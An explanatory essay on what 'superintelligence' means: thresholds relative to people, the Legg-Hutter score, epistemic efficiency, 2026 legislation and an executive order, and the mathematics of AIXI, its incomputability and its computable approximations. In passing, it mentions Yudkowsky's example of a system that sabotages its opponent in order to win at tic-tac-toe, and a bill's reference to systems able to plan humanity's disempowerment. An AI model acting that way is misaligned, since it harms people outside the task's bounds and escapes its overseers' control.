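# Superintelligence and the limits of maximal intelligence

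## What superintelligence has been taken to mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writers who use the word mean machines. Philosophers and futurists were the first to use the term, and by 2026 it had appeared in company names, a bill in the US Congress and a presidential order.

The word "superintelligence" can also suggest maximal intelligence, a much stronger idea than exceeding human intelligence. An agent is maximally intelligent if no possible agent could outperform it on a stated measure. A machine could far outperform every human and still fall well short of this maximum, just as a jet is much faster than any runner but far slower than light. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about the resources needed to perform as well as possible, and some show that doing so is impossible. Whether these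 theorems limit superintelligence depends on which meaning is intended and on how far above human performance the mathematical limits lie.

Writers have defined superintelligence by comparison with people, by the top of a formal scale, and by what an observer can predict about a system's mistakes.

### Thresholds relative to people

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Yudkowsky quotes this line in *Superintelligent*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital last revised in 2016, and treats Good's term as an older name for superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a mind that performs far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few exceptions that Good's definition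 does not. Neither definition makes clear whether the machine has to outperform one person or many people working together. The difference matters because a large laboratory can do things that none of its members could do alone.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) settle that point by comparing superintelligence with groups of people. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better, in about a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, it would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of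 skilled labour in about a year or less.

The 2010 date keeps the comparison fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a threshold relative to people would otherwise move. In the extreme case, a team could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem, which experts limited to 2010 technology and ten years could not do.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, "human obsolescence", which a system meets if it performs virtually the same alone as it does working with a large group of people. They set it aside, partly because the name could mislead readers. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to decide which outputs were worth having.

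In the threshold sense, a system becomes superintelligent when it passes a certain mark, which would in principle happen on a particular date. But nobody will run the contest that Genewein and colleagues describe, let alone run it for every kind of task. The evidence would have to be indirect, and it would be hard to interpret if the system were far beyond any research field in one subject and poor in another. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because its superhuman ability covers only one domain. They do not specify how many weaknesses a general system may have before "virtually all" stops being true.

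### The top of a measure

A threshold also leaves open how far intelligence could go beyond it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A figure like that requires a scale with units, but people ordinarily talk about intelligence without one.

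The best-known formal measure of intelligence is the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which no machine can run. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two loosely marked regions. Real systems can approach this endpoint but never reach it.

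Reaching a maximum differs from passing a threshold. Establishing it requires a proof that nothing could score higher, because winning a contest does not rule out a better challenger. The proof holds only for the measure in question. A maximum can also be unimpressive. A careful child can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, and no being of any intelligence can do better against perfect opposition. The headroom in tic-tac-toe, meaning the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible, is zero.

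Yudkowsky allows for such cases by grading machine performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. A superintelligence is then a system that is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or optimal where nothing better is possible. He also warns that a domain may be broader than it appears. A system with a strong goal of winning a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player, and there is plenty of room to outperform humans once such actions are included.

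### Efficiency relative to an observer

The same Arbital entry contains a third idea, which resembles the efficient market in economics. A share price can turn out to be badly wrong, but an ordinary investor cannot tell in advance, from public information, that Microsoft's shares will be 20 per cent higher in six months. If the evidence for that were available, other traders would already have acted on it.

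Yudkowsky applies this to estimates of any quantity. Even a superintelligence may be unable to state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But a person should not be able to say that its figure is probably 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the system has already taken that into account. In symbols, let X be the true number and x the system's estimate. The system is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if

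E[X | x, everything the observer knows] = x,

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The error may be large. The observer just has no idea which way it goes.

A parallel condition, instrumental efficiency, covers action. Suppose someone predicts that a system pursuing a goal U will follow plan π₀, and then thinks of a plan π₁ that would, as far as anyone can see, achieve more of U. If the system is instrumentally efficient relative to people, the prediction is probably wrong. But the system may not choose π₁ either, because there may be an even better plan that no person has thought of.

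Efficiency is easy to achieve on a single question. A program that gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads is efficient relative to every human, without being cleverer than any of them. Efficiency on all questions at once is far more demanding, and comes close to the human-obsolescence test. If a person could see the direction of a system's errors, they could correct them, and the two together would outperform the system alone. An efficient system leaves no such correction to be made. A single reliable correction would therefore refute a claim of efficiency, while failure to find one, even over years, only makes the claim more plausible.

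A superintelligence does not have to be all-knowing or all-powerful. Yudkowsky expects physical law to limit any superintelligence, but adds that the limits need not be low. He compares this to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect someone inside it.

### Chess under each definition

Chess engines have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and the world champion would have no realistic chance in a match against a good engine on a phone. Engines therefore meet any threshold for chess ability that is set relative to people. They are still not superintelligences, because their ability, like AlphaGo's, is limited to one game.

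The engine is also not maximal, even at chess. The game is finite, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw under perfect play. A maximal player would never make a move that worsened its result under perfect play. Newer engines keep beating older ones from both sides of the same opening, which could not happen if the older engines played perfectly. Programmers have computed the perfect result for positions with seven or fewer pieces and stored it in tables. These tables are maximal for those positions, but they don't cover the first thirty moves of an ordinary game.

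The efficiency standard gives a different result again, because an engine can be far better than every human at winning games and still not be efficient, relative to a good human player, in evaluating a particular position. A grandmaster who disagrees with an engine's move should nearly always assume that the engine is right. But in some blocked positions, which players call fortresses, one side has extra material and no way to break through. Engines have often scored such positions as nearly won when an experienced player could see a draw, and so knew that the score was too high.

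### The word in law and government

Lawmakers and officials gave the word further meanings in 2026. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general level of capability.

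The word "match" sets a far lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues use. What they call AGI, a system at the level of the median person, could already meet it, depending on which humans a court took as the standard. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports that Sanders's office has also described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar. The difference would matter a good deal to a developer, since the proposed penalties include up to twenty years in prison.

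The US executive branch now uses the term without requiring any particular level of capability. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition includes spam filters. Existing statutes keep their wording, and Trump's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

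Usage has since split. NASA's public explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), now uses the order's vocabulary, although it is more than two years older than the order. California's governor told state agencies to go on writing "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu predicted Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly what the technology industry means by the word. In a federal document from late 2026, the term may therefore imply nothing about how a system compares with people.

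### Agents, probability and computation

The formal work on maximal intelligence relies on a small stock of concepts from decision theory and computer science.

An agent is anything that receives observations and produces actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. A policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and its task is to maximize the expected total. A thermostat is a very simple agent whose environment is the room. Its policy is "heat when below 19 degrees", and its reward could be minus the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees.

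Bayes' rule tells an agent how to change its beliefs when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one with two heads, and someone picks a coin at random and tosses three heads in a row. The two-headed coin always produces that result and the fair coin produces it one time in eight, so the probability that the chosen coin has two heads rises from a prior of 1/2 to 8/9. Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, so the agent must already have one.

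A question is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer, as is the case for whether a number is prime. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's output, looping forever if the output is that D stops, and stopping otherwise. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Faster hardware does not help with an incomputable problem. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could work through every position, but there are roughly 10⁴⁴ of them.

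Running time separates what a machine can do in principle from what it can do in practice. Comparing every pair of names in a list of n takes about n² steps, which is polynomial time. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential time. With n = 100 and a billion steps a second, the first job takes a hundred-thousandth of a second. The second takes about 40 trillion years, and a computer twice as fast could handle only one more switch in the same time.

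P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is whether a van can visit a list of towns and return home within 1,000 kilometres. It is easy to check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for finding one that works for every list. The van problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt but no one has disproved.

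Hardness in this sense nearly always refers to the worst case, the most difficult input of a given size. An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances. For example, if the towns lie on a circle and the roads between them are straight, the shortest tour visits them in order around the circle.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, addressed the same difficulty in human choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that economists credited people with knowledge and powers of calculation that no one has. People have limited time, memory and information, a condition Simon later called bounded rationality. They cope by deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard, which he later called satisficing. Someone selling a house can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without working out the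 best response to every possible sequence of future offers. However, a seller who sets a foolish price is also satisficing, and Simon's description does not distinguish that seller from a shrewd one. Later researchers made that distinction with bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

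## The ideal agent AIXI and why no machine can run it

Bounded optimality takes a machine's speed and memory as given. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, instead assumed unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that a machine with such power could play perfect chess but still could not drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly how traffic behaves or what counts as driving well. AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, is a proposal for what such a machine should compute when it does not know its environment in advance. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of learning with exhaustive planning.

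### A prior from program length

When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. Both rules fit the data, so a preference for 10 has to come from the prior. Solomonoff quantified this preference by giving more weight to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs.

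The underlying measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(x) = the smallest l(p) for which U(p) = x.

Here x is a string of bits, p is a program, l(p) is the program's length in bits, and U is the reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

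Solomonoff's prior counts every program that fits, not only the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

If the machine U is fed coin tosses instead of a written program, any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x. The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another.

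The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. This is Bayes' rule, because each new bit eliminates the programs that output something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. If some computable process generates the data, the predictions of this method, called Solomonoff induction, converge on the true probabilities with few errors along the way.

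### The score and the action rule

An agent has to act as well as predict, so its hypotheses must describe how the world responds. Legg and Hutter consider every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This leaves room for chance, because a program can compute the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the toss. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

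Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all such environments μ.

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The resulting score is Υ (capital upsilon).

A narrowly skilled agent scores very low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would get nearly full reward in the chess environment. But the rules of chess take many bits to write down, so that environment has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue would get almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, because the learner can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

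To reach the highest possible score, AIXI chooses at step t the action

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−l(q)).

The symbol in brackets after each "max" or Σ is what varies. Each a is an action, and each e is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The agent's life ends at step m. The expression is easiest to read from the right. There, q ranges over the programs that output exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when they receive the actions a₁ to aₘ. The sum of their weights 2^(−l(q)) measures how plausible that complete history is, given everything the agent has seen so far. The bracket before it adds up the rewards still to come. Each Σ(e) then averages over what the environment might do, each max(a) takes the best available action, and "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum. Averaging and maximizing alternate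 because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action.

AIXI's rule leads it to explore without a separate instruction to do so. Genewein and colleagues explain that trying an unfamiliar action has a high expected reward when the result could improve many later choices. Once AIXI is sure enough about its environment, it stops experimenting.

### A world with three possibilities

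A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose an agent has two buttons, Left and Right, and ten rounds to press them. Only three environments are possible:

- In "Left pays", which takes 2 bits to describe, each press of Left earns 0.1 and Right earns nothing.
- In "Right pays", which takes 3 bits, each press of Right earns 0.1 and Left earns nothing.
- In "Patience", which takes 5 bits, nothing pays until the tenth round, when the agent earns 1 if it has pressed Left every time.

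We can compare two policies. Under "Stay", the agent presses Left in all ten rounds. Under "Switch", it presses Left once, keeps pressing Left if that earns a reward, and otherwise presses Right from then on.

| Environment | Weight | Reward of Stay | Reward of Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays (2 bits) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right pays (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Patience (5 bits) | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
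| Weighted score | | 0.281 | 0.3625 |

Switch has the highest expected score, 0.3625, and AIXI's rule leads to it. If the first press of Left earns nothing, that eliminates "Left pays" and leaves "Right pays" with a weight of 1/8 and "Patience" with 1/32, so their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. Changing to Right then has an expected reward of 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, against 1/5 × 1 = 0.2 for pressing Left to the end. Starting with Right would have scored at most 0.35. An agent that knew its environment from the beginning could reach 13/32, or about 0.406. Switch scores less than this because the agent has to find out which environment it is in.

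In "Patience", however, the best policy overall earns nothing, while the unresponsive Stay earns everything. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights. In any single environment, some other agent may do better. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins the note and answering "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player says "Yes" without hesitation, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who says "Yes" a thirteenth time. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

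Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in every environment where a general agent can do so. The proof doesn't cover environments like "Patience", where a reasonable early experiment does permanent damage. The choice of reference machine also matters, because another machine could give the three environments different lengths, and therefore different weights, making Stay the winner.

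The average also affects comparisons with real systems. AIXI begins with no data, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with a network design and its training method rather than a trained language model. A fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialized system could beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that advantage would have to disappear as the set of tasks grew towards all computable ones.

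### Why no program can compute AIXI

The first obstacle is that no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every string. Suppose one could, and it were 10,000 bits long. A programmer could then add a short loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one with a K greater than one million. The loop might take another 1,000 bits and the number one million about 20, so the complete program would be about 11,000 bits long. But it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K would fail the same way, because the programmer can raise the target from a million to a billion by adding only ten bits.

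A computer can still estimate K(x) from above by running all short programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can know when it has, because some shorter program may still be running, and Turing's theorem rules out a general test of whether it will ever stop.

AIXI might still, in principle, be able to choose the right action without knowing any exact value of K. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can choose AIXI's actions. Suppose one could. An adversarial environment could then contain a copy of it and use that copy to work out what AIXI would do at every step. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent takes that action, but gives the full reward for ever once the agent does anything else.

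This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some prior weight w greater than zero. Inside it, AIXI earns nothing at every step. Since AIXI learns to predict the rewards that its own behaviour brings, its forecast of future reward falls towards zero and eventually drops below w. But the adversarial environment has predicted every percept correctly and with certainty, so its weight is still at least w. A different action would therefore have an expected value of at least w, which is more than AIXI expects from carrying on. AIXI would take that action, and the program would have chosen the wrong one. No such program can exist, whatever the reference machine.

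### Approaching the ideal

Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. K is "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its estimate and will eventually settle on the right value, though there is no general way to tell when it has. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an agent without it gives no guidance to people building real systems. They found that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future, is not limit computable, so finite computation cannot approximate it even in the limit.

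They traced the failure to two features of the definition. One is the need to break ties. If two actions still look equally good after a billion steps of computing, they may be exactly equal, in which case either will do, or they may differ in a decimal place the computation has not reached. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other, odder feature is that the original formula counts only rewards in futures that continue for ever, although some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts at some point, as though the world had ended. Leike and Hutter illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while the second gives almost no reward but lets the world go on without further reward. An agent using the original formula chooses the second. Counting each reward as it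 arrives corrects this.

With both changes, an agent within ε of optimal is limit computable, even with an unlimited future. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so little is lost. But nobody can run a limit-computable agent with confidence, because at any moment its current choice may be far from the final one, and there is no general way to check. If the agent knew its environment, and knew that the environment would never end, an ordinary program could find a policy within ε of the best. AIXI is therefore beyond computation because of its uncertainty over all programs, not because of the planning.

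Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the universal intelligence score is also computable only in the limit, which complicates any attempt to turn it into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environment programs at random and averaging an agent's results. Such a test would estimate the score from a finite sample and leave out the agent's performance in environments outside it.

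### Computable substitutes and what they cost

The obvious way to get a computable agent is to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), proposed running every program of at most l bits for at most t steps before each action and using the best output. In the developed version, AIXItl, each candidate program supplies an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Since a program's estimate could be too high, Hutter admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never are. Judged by these provable estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

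The time needed to compute each action is of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, each program is as long as 125 characters of text, which is far too short for a decent chess program. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length. If each one ran for a millionth of a second, a single action would take about 10²⁹⁵ seconds. Sharing the work among 10⁸⁰ computers, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would reduce this to 10²¹⁵ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

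AIXItl uses an idea that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives each program p a share 2^(−l(p)) of the computer's time, where l(p) is the program's length in bits, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct answer. A simple variant runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on, so the programs take turns in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

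Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, restates Levin's guarantee. If p is the fastest program for the problem, the search takes at most 2^(l(p)) times as long as running p and checking its answer. This multiplier does not grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best possible method in the usual notation of computer science, which ignores constant factors. The multiplier is about a billion for a 30-bit program and, again, 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit program.

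Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplier to 5. His algorithm spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for any that establish that some program p solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10 per cent calculating those limits for the input in hand, and 80 per cent running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. For an input x, the total time is at most

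5T + dB + c,

where T is the proven time limit for p on x, B is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on x. Hutter's example was the multiplication of large tables of numbers. If a much faster method existed, together with a proof that it worked, his algorithm would come within a factor of about 5 of its speed on large enough tables, even if no mathematician had ever thought of it.

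The problem with "large enough" is the size of the constants d and c. The constant d is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t)), where l(t) is the length of the program that calculates the time limit. The constant c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps, and proofs that a program is correct are usually far longer. Hutter concedes that the constants are "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about notation that leaves constants out.

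Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a longer one that runs faster. Hutter avoids this by considering only programs that can be proved correct.

A more practical attempt followed in 2011, when Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict each percept from a limited stretch of recent history. Instead of planning exhaustively, their agent sampled possible futures at random and concentrated on the promising ones. It learned several small games from experience alone, including a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Using the smaller family of models allowed the agent to run on an ordinary computer, but removed the guarantee that it could cope with any computable world. Genewein and colleagues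 call such methods an active area of research, but acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Large predictors as approximations

Genewein and colleagues argue that the training of large language models nevertheless approximates the same ideal. The drawer from the previous section, with one fair coin and one two-headed coin, shows how this could work. Suppose someone trains a neural network on millions of sequences of tosses, each from a coin picked at random. After every toss, the network receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. After three heads, the two-headed coin has probability 8/9, so the network minimizes its average penalty by giving another head a probability of 8/9 + 1/2 × 1/9, or 17/18. A network that learns to minimize the penalty during training will then predict as if it applied Bayes'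 rule to the two coins, although nobody programmed the rule into it.

The same training on a wider range of processes than the two coins produces a predictor that weighs more hypotheses. If the training data came from all programs, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, the perfect predictor would be Solomonoff's. Internet text comes from a very broad mixture of processes, including arithmetic, computer programs, arguments and chess games, so Genewein and colleagues describe large-scale training on it as a resource-bounded approximation of this universal predictor that improves as models grow.

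The other half of AIXI is planning, and the predictor may be able to do much of that too. Self-AIXI, an agent Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict its own future actions. It then chooses the next action that looks best if it goes on to behave as predicted. Because it learns from these improved choices, it comes to predict further improvements. Under certain conditions its behaviour converges on AIXI's, without searching through every possible future at each step. Current models get additional training on rewards and use extra computing time to reason, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how far this amounts to something similar.

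This argument describes the goal of training, but it does not show how close any system has come to it. The processes behind human text are not Solomonoff's mixture, and a network may not learn the best predictions possible for its size. Genewein and colleagues call their own arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as remaining weaknesses. The case against is not decisive either. AIXItl and Levin search need so much computation because they try programs blindly, so they are little guide to how much is needed by methods that adjust a single large model step by step.

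### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI would have a defect even if someone could run it. Its hypotheses include every computable environment and no others, but AIXI is not computable. They therefore exclude any environment that contains another AIXI or AIXI itself.

The omission undermines the learning guarantee. A Bayesian agent's predictions are sure to converge on the truth if it initially gave the true environment a positive probability, a condition that game theorists call a "grain of truth". Two AIXIs playing against each other do not meet this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypotheses does not work. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each calculates the best reply to that list. Ann's best reply may not be on Bob's list, so Bob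 adds it. This changes his beliefs and may change his own best reply, which may not be on Ann's list. When she adds it, her best reply may change in turn. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the policies that are best given those lists.

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to build such lists in 2015, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number q, and the program may consult the same oracle. It avoids Turing's contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer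 is allowed. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and that agents equipped with one can include each other among their hypotheses.

These agents still treat their own choices as outside the world they are trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues remove that separation. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper extends reflective oracles to this case and also offers an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it exists and that agents of this kind can predict one another consistently.

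The change affects what the ideal agent does. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Each gets more reward by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other program's choice will defect. The agents in the new theory treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar program will choose, so they can cooperate and get more reward.

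Decision theorists have long disputed whether that is rational. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should count only what its action causes, and choosing to cooperate does not cause the twin to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow a given action. The Legg-Hutter score cannot be used to settle the dispute because it compares policies in a fixed environment, and here the environment contains a program that changes whenever the agent's own program does.

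## Whether intelligence has a single scale with a top

The Legg-Hutter score gives every agent a number between 0 and 1, and no agent scores higher than AIXI. Using this score to measure intelligence assumes that any two agents can be compared and that some agent is at least as intelligent as every other. Either assumption could be false while the other is true. For example, any two whole numbers can be compared, but there is no largest one. Conversely, there may be no way to rank a chef against a surgeon in overall skill, even if a third person is at least as good as both of them at cooking and surgery.

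### Bounded scores and their units

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether a highest possible intelligence would rule out an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent successors. It would in a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, where players soon reach perfect play and can't improve further. In a world of chess, perfect play is beyond any existing computer, so programs can keep improving without reaching the maximum. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

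Hutter imagined giving each chess program a score I between 0 and 1, with 1 for perfect play. Replacing I with 1/(1 − I) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. The programs and their order are the same, but the new scale has no ceiling. He found the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

For some purposes, the scale 1/(1 − I) is more informative than I. If I is the probability that a system completes one step of a job without a mistake, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps it takes to make its first mistake. A system with I = 0.99 completes a 1,000-step job without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts, while one with I = 0.999 does so 37 per cent of the time. Hutter conceded that, among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survive,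 much as a split second decides a race.

The choice of units therefore affects how far apart two agents appear to be, and how close people appear to be to the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, but not which agent ranks higher. Hutter doubted that people are near the top, given how far dogs are above worms and people above dogs, but he could not rule it out.

### How the weighting changes the order

The order of the agents can depend on the reference machine, as it does for Stay and Switch in the two-button example. For prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed extra program, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, and the limit on the number of mistakes in Solomonoff induction, by at most a constant.

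Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not its forecast was right, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't try.

Their "dogmatic prior" relies on this. It can be built for any computable policy, such as always pressing Left. The prior uses a trap environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent presses Left, but never gives a reward again once the agent presses anything else. Some reference machine gives the trap a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. As long as the agent presses Left, the two predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. Pressing anything else has an expected reward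 of at most ε/(1 + ε), since only the usual mixture would give any reward. If ε is 0.01, AIXI will keep pressing Left as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. The new machine still simulates the old one well. With ε at 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to run any of the old machine's programs.

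An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI on some machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents even AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

One way to avoid choosing weights is to call an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, which economists call Pareto optimality. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are included. If two agents ever behave differently, they choose different actions after some history. One computable environment reproduces that history and then gives full reward forever to the first agent's choice and nothing to the second's. Another does the opposite,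 so each agent does better than the other in one of the two.

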